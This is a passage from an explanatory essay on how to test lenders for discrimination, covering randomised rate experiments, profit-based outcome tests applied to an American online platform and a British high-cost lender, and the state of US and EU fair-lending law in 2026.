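A bank that has already run a pricing experiment can do a cheaper test. It can train the model on its ordinary loans, use it to predict repayment at the experiment's rates, and compare the predictions with actual repayment. Some lenders have such data. Karlan and Zinman mention an earlier study by the economist Lawrence Ausubel that used experiments run by a large American credit card company.

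### Costs and consent

Randomising loan terms costs the lender money when most of the random terms are cheaper than its normal ones, as they were in both experiments. In South Africa, the average discount was 3.5 percentage points a month, or 35 rand a month for each 1,000 rand owed, and the lender bore all of the revenue and repayment risk. In Mexico, the normal rate was about 55 percent a year. When a cardholder with the average debt of about 1,200 pesos moved to 15 percent, the bank lost about 480 pesos a year in interest.

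Using only lower rates makes the experiments easier to defend, because nobody pays a higher rate than before. But neither experiment measured how people would repay at rates above the normal one, which an auditor needs to know if the complaint is that a group paid too much. The auditor can instead give the overcharged group lower rates and see whether repayment improves.

The Mexican bank raised everyone's minimum payment from 4 percent to either 5 or 10 percent. Compared with the 5 percent minimum, the 10 percent minimum led to about eight more defaults per 1,000 cardholders during the experiment, but about ten fewer by the end of 2014. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that a default lowered the chance of having a new formal loan a year later by 65 percentage points. The bank sent cardholders letters with their new terms but did not tell them that they were in a study or how long the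 terms would last. When the study ended, customers who had paid 15 percent interest went back to about 55 percent.

Loan officers in the South African trial told borrowers that the computer had set the surprise rate. Telling borrowers about the experiment in advance could have spoiled it, because someone who expects a discount may refuse a rate she would otherwise accept. This reason doesn't apply to trials on existing customers, such as the Mexican one, because those customers had no offer to accept. A bank could tell them that it had set their terms at random and when those terms would end, although they might then change their borrowing in anticipation.

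A trial of swapped terms would also be difficult because it would give some men smaller loans and some women larger ones on the basis of sex. A bank could avoid this by drawing every borrower's terms at random from the same list and comparing the results for men and women afterwards. The list would need to include the terms that each sex normally receives. Some people would still get less money than they asked for, or more debt than the bank thinks they can manage. Consent matters more here than for a price cut, because neither the bank nor the borrower knows in advance which loan is better for the borrower.

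## Judging by profit: audits of two online lenders

A trial of swapped terms needs a lender willing to set terms at random. An auditor who has only the records of past loans can more simply check whether the lender earned more on its loans to one group than to another. If it charged women more than their risk warranted, its loans to women should have been unusually profitable. Economists call this an outcome test. It measures how the loans turned out and does not estimate what terms anyone would have received as a member of another group.

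The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker, who held that people will give up income to act on a prejudice. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, argued that a bank biased against Black applicants would accept white applicants who were barely profitable and turn down Black applicants with the same prospects. The Black applicants it approved would have met a stricter standard, so the bank would earn more on their loans. He criticised the mortgage studies of his day for comparing approval rates among similar applicants without looking at profits.

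### Why default rates mislead

Default rates are easier to find than profits. In the early 1990s, several American columnists noted that Black mortgage borrowers defaulted more often than white ones and concluded that banks did not discriminate. Yinger (1996) rebutted this argument in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination*, noting that even Becker had mistakenly used default rates in place of profits in a magazine column.

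The main problem is that a default rate is an average over everyone who got a loan, while discrimination affects the people close to the cut-off. Suppose a bank knows every applicant's risk exactly and lends to anyone whose risk is below 10 percent. Two groups of 1,000 people apply:

| Risk of default | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 100 |
| 6% | 300 | 300 |
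| 9% | 100 | 500 |
| 12% | 100 | 100 |

The bank lends to 900 people in each group. In group A, 37 (4.1 percent) default, and in group B, 65 (7.2 percent) do. Judged by default rates, the bank appears easier on group B, although it uses the same cut-off for both.

Now suppose the bank is biased and accepts members of group B only if their risk is below 8 percent. It lends to 400 of them, and 20 (5 percent) default. The bank has turned away 500 members of group B whom it would have accepted if they were in group A, and group B still has the higher default rate.

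Economists call this problem inframarginality. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), Gaebler and Goel give an example in which both groups face the same cut-off, a 50 percent chance of repayment. In one group 71 percent of borrowers repay and in the other 64 percent, so the outcome test wrongly indicates that the first group faced a stricter standard. Tootell made the related point in *Defaults, Denials, and Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (1993) that studies of defaults leave out rejected applicants, who are the people most likely to have suffered discrimination.

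According to Yinger, controlling for income and credit history does not solve the problem, because lenders cannot see everything that affects repayment. For example, some borrowers have relatives who would cover a missed payment. If Black borrowers are less likely to have such relatives, they may default more often than white borrowers with the same income and credit history, even at a bank that holds Black borrowers to a higher standard.

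Yinger adds that most "default" studies count foreclosures, which are partly the lender's choice. A lender that renegotiates with white borrowers but forecloses on Black borrowers will raise the recorded default rate of Black borrowers by discriminating. The cost of a default also varies, so a group that defaults more often can still be more profitable.

### When profits mislead too

Average profits can hide bias for the same reason that default rates can. Suppose the bank in the example makes one-year loans at 15 percent to everyone and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. With the same cut-off for both groups, it earns 10.3 percent on group A and 6.7 percent on group B. The stricter cut-off for group B raises the profit on that group to 9.3 percent, still less than on group A, so comparing average profits doesn't reveal the bias against group B.

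An auditor can avoid this by looking only at the borrowers who barely qualified. At the biased bank, the riskiest borrowers accepted from group A have a 9 percent risk and return 4.7 percent, while the riskiest accepted from group B have a 6 percent risk and return 8.1 percent. The gap in returns shows that the bank set a higher bar for group B.

Average profits become informative if the lender prices each loan according to its risk. To earn 8 percent on a loan with default probability p, the lender needs an interest rate r such that:

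(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.08

A lender that aims to earn 8 percent on average on every loan would charge 10.2 percent to a borrower with a 2 percent risk of default, 14.9 percent at 6 percent risk and 18.7 percent at 9 percent. Each group's loans would then return 8 percent on average, whatever its mix of risks. A gap between the groups' returns suggests that the lender misjudged someone's risk or charged for something other than risk. If it thinks a woman with a 6 percent risk has a 7 percent risk, it will charge her 16.1 percent instead of 14.9, and loans like hers will return 9.2 percent on average.

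### An American lending platform

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, applied this reasoning to a large American online platform. They had records of 79,251 three-year unsecured personal loans from 2019. Software approved and priced every loan without human involvement and without using race or sex. The platform also shared all the variables in its risk model, which outside auditors rarely see.

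The audits measured profit by the internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the present value of all repayments equals the money lent. This rate accounts for the timing of payments as well as their size. For each group, they combined all the loans into one stream of monthly payments and calculated one annual return.

| Borrowers | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate | Annual return |
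|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |

Women and men paid almost the same rate, but women defaulted less, so the platform earned 0.8 percentage points more on them. On an outstanding balance of $5,000, that is about $40 a year. Black borrowers paid 0.8 points more than white borrowers, but the extra interest did not make up for their higher default rate. Coots and colleagues conclude that the platform's pricing favoured men and Black borrowers relative to their actual risk.

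The test assumes that the platform wanted the same return on every loan. In fact, it set higher targets for riskier loans, as a cautious lender would. It measured a loan's risk by the share of the principal it expected to lose:

expected loss = (1/P₀) × Σ f(t) × (Pₜ − Rₜ)

Here P₀ is the original loan, f(t) is the probability of default in month t, Pₜ is the principal still owed and Rₜ is what the lender expects to recover. If women had been the riskier group, the platform would have intended to earn a higher return on their loans. But men and Black borrowers were among the groups with the highest targets and the largest actual losses, so they should have been slightly more profitable than other borrowers, not less.

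The platform's average target was about 6.8 percent, and the groups' averages differed by only about a tenth of a point. If the targets and returns are comparable, loans to every group, including Black borrowers, earned more than the platform had aimed for. One possible reason is that most repayments took place during the pandemic. A shock that affected men's and women's finances differently could also create a gap in realised profits, even if the original prices were correct.

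### Inferring race and sex

American lenders are not allowed to ask applicants for personal loans about their race or sex, so the platform estimated both. It estimated sex from first names and race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines the racial distribution of a surname with that of the area where the person lives. Coots and colleagues used the resulting probabilities as weights, so a loan to a borrower with a 70 percent chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a loan in the Black group. Assigning each borrower to the most likely group gave similar results.

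The platform could not infer sex for 17 percent of borrowers or race for about 15 percent. Wrong guesses usually shrink the measured gaps. If one in five people counted in each group belonged in the other, a true gap of 1.3 points in returns would appear as 0.8. But the errors in race are probably not random. A Black borrower with a common surname in a mostly white area will count mainly as white, so the Black group in the audit over-represents people from Black neighbourhoods.

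### Errors in the risk estimates

The platform did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same variables, without race or sex, and compared its predictions with actual defaults. The model was accurate for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It slightly overestimated women's risk and clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

They also had indirect evidence about the platform's own risk scores. Its interest rates should rise with these scores, so if the scores are accurate, borrowers paying the same rate should default equally often. But at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. An auditor needs only interest rates, defaults and group labels to run this check.

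A model can make such errors without any prejudice in its design. Suppose that among borrowers with identical files, 12 percent of men and 10 percent of women default. A model that does not use sex will estimate about 11 percent for both, and the lender will overcharge the women and undercharge the men. Coots and colleagues suggest that access to informal help from family and friends could explain such differences in default rates, but they could not identify the cause.

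Adding race and sex to the model removed the errors for every group, but its score for ranking borrowers by risk barely rose, from 0.665 to 0.667 (random guessing scores 0.5). A lender that judges its model only by overall accuracy could therefore miss such errors.

American law bars lenders from using the corrected model, but Coots and colleagues estimated how it would affect 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They first estimated how the platform's approvals and rates depended on the original risk score, then replaced that score with the corrected one, according to an earlier version of the paper, *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*.

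| Borrowers | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.5 points | about 0 |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Black | about −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 point | about 0 |

The correction would make more women eligible for loans but would not lower their average rate. Race and sex enter the model together, so higher risk estimates for Black women may offset lower ones for other women. The main change in prices would be an increase for men and Black borrowers. A regulator who saw the profit gap as unfair to women would have to decide whether the correction was an improvement.

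Men and Black borrowers might also have been better at shopping around, accepting only the platform's more generous offers. To test this, Coots and colleagues predicted the return on each approved loan from its risk, amount and interest rate, as if every applicant had accepted the first offer. The gaps remained, but the result relies heavily on extrapolation. They based the predictions on the 2019 borrowers, who had all accepted an offer, whereas only 14.7 percent of approved applicants in the later data had done so.

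A lender can earn a lower profit on one group and still treat its members badly in some respects. Suppose a platform charges people in Black neighbourhoods half a point more than their estimated risk justifies, but errors in its risk model lower Black borrowers' rates by one point. The test would show only the net result, a half-point advantage.

The test also doesn't measure how a lender treats the applicants it rejects. Coots and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses some minority applicants at random and gives fair terms to the rest. Its profits would still be equal across groups.

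### High-cost loans in British branches

Other economists have studied rejections by finding the applicants who barely qualified. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studies a British company whose average first loan was about £290 for five and a half months, at an annual rate of 663 percent, and 35 percent of borrowers defaulted. The company also took applications online and by phone, but the study covers only its 24 branches, because they were the only place where chance determined who handled an application.

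Each branch assigned new applicants to its loan examiners by blind rotation, and rotated immigrants among examiners of the same background. Examiners could only approve or reject applications, and the company set the loan terms. The data cover 45,507 first-time applications and 254 examiners from 2012 to 2014.

Some examiners were much more lenient than others. Suppose a strict examiner and a lenient one each see 1,000 similar applicants. The strict one lends to 600, and the company earns £150,000 in total. The lenient one lends to 700, and it earns £170,000. The additional 100 borrowers are people whom only the lenient examiner would accept, and they bring in an extra £20,000, or £200 each. In general:

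profit per marginal borrower = difference in total profit / difference in number of borrowers

Dobbie and colleagues made this calculation for each group, with statistical controls. They measured long-run profit, which is everything a borrower paid the company minus everything it lent them, including later loans. Later loans matter because the company earned most of its money from customers who kept topping up their loans. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

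| Comparison | Marginal profit, first group | Extra marginal profit, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Native-born and immigrant applicants | £197 | £570 |
| Younger and older applicants | £340 | £348 |
| Men and women | £171 | −£10 |

The company was rejecting immigrants and older people who would have been more profitable than some of the native-born and younger people it accepted. It showed no sign of bias against women, but that estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be about £250 in either direction.

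Comparing average profits instead would have shown gaps of only £102 for immigrants and £88 for older borrowers, and would have wrongly suggested bias against women.

Dobbie and colleagues attribute the bias to the examiners' pay. Examiners received a bonus for each loan and lost money when a borrower defaulted within the first few months, but later profits did not affect their pay. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default early than other applicants with the same long-run profitability, possibly because they had less cash to fall back on. An examiner who wanted to avoid early defaults would reject these applicants even without prejudice.

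In support, they found no statistically significant differences in early default between marginal applicants of different groups. That evidence is weak because the margin of error was about 20 percentage points, so even a large gap could be insignificant. Marginal older applicants defaulted 14 points less often than younger ones. The examiners' decisions are stronger evidence, because they were nearly as good as a machine learning model at avoiding defaults but worse than random choice at picking profitable customers.

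The method assumes that examiners affect profits only by approving or rejecting applicants, and that a lenient examiner would accept everyone a strict one would. It also assumes that every group costs the same to serve. The results for immigrants and older applicants held up even when Dobbie and colleagues assumed that lending to them was considerably riskier.

This kind of test doesn't always find bias. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson estimated default rates of 6.9 percent for marginal minority mortgage borrowers in America and 6.3 percent for other marginal borrowers. This is no evidence that lenders held minority borrowers to a higher standard.

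In the British study, the finding of bias also depended on the outcome measured. A test based on repayment of the first loan would have found no clear bias, while one based on long-run profit found a large one. But profit measures only the lender's gain. The £570 came from immigrants who kept paying rates of several hundred percent, and Dobbie and colleagues say they cannot tell whether rejected applicants were better or worse off without the loans.

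### Comparing swaps with profits

The American platform never received an applicant's sex, so the direct gap is zero by construction. The total gap is also close to zero, because women and men paid almost the same average rate. Swapping terms between women and men would therefore change the outcome for hardly any borrowers. Yet the platform earned more on women because it overestimated their risk.

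A swap test compares women's loan terms with men's, while the profit test compares women's terms with women's risk. If women are safer borrowers than the model predicts, giving them the same terms as men overcharges them, and a swap test does not detect this.

The profit test can fail in the opposite way, because it takes repayment under the actual terms as given. Suppose men and women are equally good borrowers, with an 8 percent risk of default on a one-year loan at 17.4 percent. A lender wrongly believes that men have a 12 percent risk and charges them 22.7 percent. If the higher payments push men's default rate up to 12 percent, the lender's belief comes true:

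| Borrowers | Interest rate | Default rate | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Men | 22.7% | 12% | 8% |

Profits are equal, and the risk estimates match the actual defaults, so the lender passes both checks used on the American platform. But the loan terms caused a third of the men's defaults. A randomised trial would reveal this harm, as would a term swap if the data recorded everything that influenced both terms and repayment.

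The effect is probably much weaker in practice. In the Mexican credit card experiment, cutting the interest rate by 30 percentage points lowered default by only 2.5 points, which suggests a 5-point difference in rates would change default by less than half a point. The example applies better to loan terms that strain a borrower's budget more, such as a much larger loan.

The tests also need different assumptions and data:

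| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute and term swaps | A correct causal graph, no hidden confounders, overlap, and terms that the lender chose | Risk estimates that are wrong for one group |
| Average profit by group | Prices based on each borrower's risk, target returns that are equal or known, and reliable group labels | Unfair rejections, and terms that cause default |
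| Profit from marginal borrowers | Decision-makers assigned by chance who differ in strictness, and equal costs of serving each group | Unfair terms among borrowers who were never close to rejection |

The German Credit and Home Credit data used in the swap studies lack interest rates, so they can't be used for a profit test. The platform's records would be much better for both swap and profit tests, because they include its risk variables, the loan terms and every monthly payment. An analyst could use them to estimate whether the overcharge also made women more likely to default, which Coots and colleagues did not examine.

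## Lending law: which comparison it asks for

American law recognises two kinds of lending discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected attribute, which is roughly what the direct gap measures. Disparate impact means applying a neutral practice that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification, which corresponds roughly to the total gap combined with a question about repayment.

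The two main federal statutes are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages and other housing transactions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers credit of every kind. ECOA first prohibited discrimination based on sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. ECOA applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction," so a lender can break the law by approving an applicant but offering a worse amount, duration or rate on any of these grounds.

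### Treatment and the direct gap

In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, an employment case from 2020, the Supreme Court said its test of causation is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." The direct swap applies the same test. The bank in the worked example lends a man 1 more than a woman with the same income, which is disparate treatment even if the bank has no hostility toward women.

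But a lender can commit disparate treatment even when the direct gap is zero. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that now implements ECOA, treats a neutral criterion as discriminatory if the lender uses it as a proxy to help or harm a protected group. Suppose a lender penalises career breaks, as in the earlier example, because a manager wants to lend less to women. The direct gap would be zero, so a plaintiff would need evidence of the manager's reasons, such as emails.

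The reverse can also happen, as when an auditor's file omits the credit scores that a lender relied on.

Disparate treatment also doesn't depend on whether the borrower repays, unlike the criterion that Majumdar and colleagues use. If a bank charges a woman two extra percentage points of interest because of her sex, she has a claim under ECOA even if she would have repaid at either rate. She doesn't have to default to win, though a default caused by the higher rate could increase the damages she seeks.

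### Impact and the total gap

In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it required plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the disparity. The total gap doesn't identify such a policy. In the worked example, the 1 that the bank adds to men's loans is disparate treatment. Only the other 1.2 of the total gap could support a disparate-impact claim, which would challenge the income formula.

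The bank could then defend the formula by arguing that people with higher incomes can afford larger loans. For decades, the official commentary on Regulation B excused a practice that met a legitimate business need, unless the lender could reasonably meet that need "as well by means that are less disparate in their impact" (quoted in Mondaq's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*). The plaintiff might propose a formula based on the money left after rent and other debts, if it predicted repayment equally well and narrowed the gap.

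The total swap adds little to that argument, because it estimates what a woman would have received with a man's income, and neither statute requires a bank to lend to her as if she had that income.

### Disparate impact at the end of 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. The order binds federal agencies but not courts or private plaintiffs.

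The CFPB followed with a rule published on April 22, 2026. The rule removed the "effects test," the regulation's name for disparate impact, and added a sentence stating that the test does not apply under ECOA. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

The dispute is mainly about the wording of the statutes. The CFPB argues that the Supreme Court has allowed impact claims under statutes that refer to the consequences of actions, whereas ECOA only forbids discriminating "on the basis of" listed traits. Opponents reply that the Court allowed impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending, which doesn't refer to consequences either. The CFPB answers that a closely connected section of that Act does refer to consequences, and that ECOA has no equivalent.

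Opponents also note that courts must consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages under ECOA, which implies that some violations are unintentional. But a lender can also break ECOA unintentionally by failing to send an applicant a required notice, which weakens the argument. The opponents' better evidence is a 1976 Senate report that invited courts to "look at the effects of a creditor's practices." The CFPB considers such legislative history insufficient without support in the statute. One federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has held that ECOA allows impact claims, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

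Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies that test lending models, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington on May 27, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law blog, they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, so it took effect on July 21. Written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027. According to the blog, the case is likely to reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

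Other federal agencies have also retreated from enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Federal Trade Commission stopped in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In September, however, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

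How much a total gap matters legally therefore depends on the type of loan and the state. At a mortgage lender, a practice that causes such a gap could still support a claim under the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB would no longer pursue the same finding at a lender that makes only personal loans. A borrower there could still rely on state law where it allows impact claims, or ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

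A separate rule of May 1, 2026, which the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises, removed prices and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small business loans. Outside auditors therefore cannot use those data to check whether women who own businesses pay more than men.

### What lenders test

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders look for discrimination in their models. The interviews took place before the CFPB changed Regulation B and did not include people from smaller lenders or state regulators.

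Every participant who worked at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending unit. To prevent disparate treatment, these units remove protected attributes from a model's inputs and look for variables that correlate strongly with those attributes. Some units also sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. Unlike a direct swap, this review does not test whether the loan terms change.

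For disparate impact, the units mostly compare outcomes between groups. Two common measures are:

- **Adverse impact ratio:** one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 60 percent of Black applicants and 75 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.8.
- **Standardised mean difference:** the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation.

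The second measure would also work for loan terms, where it is the average total gap divided by the standard deviation of the loans. If that standard deviation were 4 in the worked example, the average gap of 2.2 would become 0.55.

For loans other than mortgages, most lenders infer applicants' race, as the American online platform did. One engineer said that tests usually covered only race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups.

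If a model shows a disparity, the lender may look for an alternative that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most participants described "drop-one" analysis, which removes one input at a time and retrains the model. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance. Other lenders accept no loss of performance. Executives can keep the original model, and staff then write a memo for regulators explaining the business reasons.

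None of the tests that Black and colleagues describe recalculates an applicant's terms after changing their race or sex, or estimates how a borrower would have repaid under different terms. The closest is one lender's comparison of predicted default rates with past ones. If the model predicts that Black and white borrowers will default about as often as they did before, the lender considers the model low-risk. But past borrowers defaulted under the terms they were given, so if worse terms caused some of the defaults, the lender will be using the effects of its own past treatment of borrowers to justify the new model.

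Lenders may also hesitate to run new tests. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add legal risk. Regulation B protects the results of some self-tests, but only if the test creates information that the lender could not get from its loan files. This protection would cover sending invented pairs of applicants to a branch but not estimating swapped terms from past loans, so a plaintiff might obtain those estimates.

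### Repayment as a defence

Repayment under hypothetical terms could still matter in a dispute over business need. Suppose a bank gives people with irregular incomes at most 12 months to repay, and more women than men have irregular incomes. Fourteen percent of borrowers with irregular incomes default, compared with 8 percent of other borrowers. The bank says the limit is necessary because borrowers with irregular incomes are risky.

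A term swap would estimate how many of the borrowers held to the shorter limit would default on 24-month loans, which have lower monthly payments. If the estimate is 9 percent, the limit causes much of the risk that the bank cites to defend it, and a 24-month limit may meet the same need with less disparity. If it is 16 percent, the bank has a stronger defence. The comparison should be between expected profits, not just default rates, because a longer loan also ties up the bank's money for longer and earns more interest.

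Swapping loan terms this way differs from the swap in the published studies. The hypothetical terms come from another policy that would apply to men and women alike, so the analyst does not need to estimate what a woman would have received as a man. The analyst also needs only the average change in repayment among the affected borrowers, not the flip rate.

Hidden confounding remains a problem if the bank made exceptions to its limit for irregular earners whom loan officers trusted. Assigning everyone with an irregular income a 12- or 24-month term at random would remove it. This trial would not use anyone's sex, so it would avoid the legal difficulty of swapping men's and women's terms.

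Such evidence could influence lenders before any lawsuit. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that lenders do not believe the law requires them to make unprofitable decisions. A bank would not have that objection to longer loans if it learned that they reduced defaults and raised profits.

### Terms set by sex

A business reason can justify a neutral practice with unequal results, but not disparate treatment. A bank that gave men smaller loans because men default more often would be treating them differently because of sex. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had required women to pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the average but held that the employer could not apply it to individual women. *Manhart* was an employment case, but Regulation B leads to the same result for credit scoring,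 since its commentary allows age as a variable but no other protected attribute.

This rule affects each part of the remedy that Majumdar and colleagues propose. An American lender could not use their risk score as defined, because it takes the applicant's sex as an input. The rule also stops lenders from correcting their risk estimates by adding race and sex to the model.

Their corrected dataset is a harder case because it uses sex to rewrite the men's records, but a model trained on those records need not take sex as an input. Many of the practitioners Black and colleagues interviewed believe that using protected attributes anywhere in a model's development risks disparate treatment, though Black and colleagues disagree with this interpretation of the law. At many lenders, the people who build models never see applicants' race or sex, and at some they may not see fairness test results.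 As a compromise, some lenders train many models without protected attributes and use group data only to choose among them.

A bank could remove the direct gap with less legal risk by adopting one formula for everyone. In the worked example, it could stop lending men the extra 1 or start lending it to women. Either change would end the disparate treatment, and the choice between them is a business decision. But the total swap would leave men with smaller loans than women who earn the same, which is disparate treatment of men.

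ECOA has an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders help groups that the ordinary market serves badly. Under the 2026 rule, commercial lenders can no longer use this exception to correct unequal terms between men and women, such as smaller loans for women. They may not select participants by race, colour, national origin or sex, and their programmes may cover only people who would not get the credit at all. The old rule also covered people who would probably get credit only "on less favorable terms." The new ban on selecting by sex does not apply to nonprofit organisations or programmes authorised by law.

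For other protected traits, such as religion or marital status, the new rule requires a counterfactual for each person. The lender must provide evidence that each participant would have been refused the credit because of that trait. The wording leaves it unclear whether the trait's direct effect or its total effect counts. If the direct effect counts, a lender can provide the evidence only if it has been discriminating. If the total effect counts, the lender must show how the trait affected each participant's finances. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concludes that the rule practically ends such programmes at commercial lenders.

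Existing programmes are also under pressure. The California Attorney General's Office announced in November (*Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices*, 2026) that a group of states had written to Wells Fargo opposing a federal investigation of the bank's programmes to expand homeownership among households of colour.

### The European Union

European law states the comparison more explicitly. Directive 2004/113 requires equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services. It defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of sex than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation." The words "would be" allow a hypothetical comparison, like the direct swap. The directive also prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Europe therefore has no equivalent of the American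 dispute over whether the law covers disparate impact.

In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal applied the direct comparison to credit. It ruled against a lender that had scored a man by his sex, first language, age and place of residence instead of his own finances, and found that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Accurate group averages are no defence in insurance either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of statistics.

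The EU's AI Act classifies software that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk. Developers of this software must examine their training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct that bias. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The high-risk category covers pricing only for life and health insurance, so it may not include software that sets the amount or interest rate of a loan after a separate credit check.
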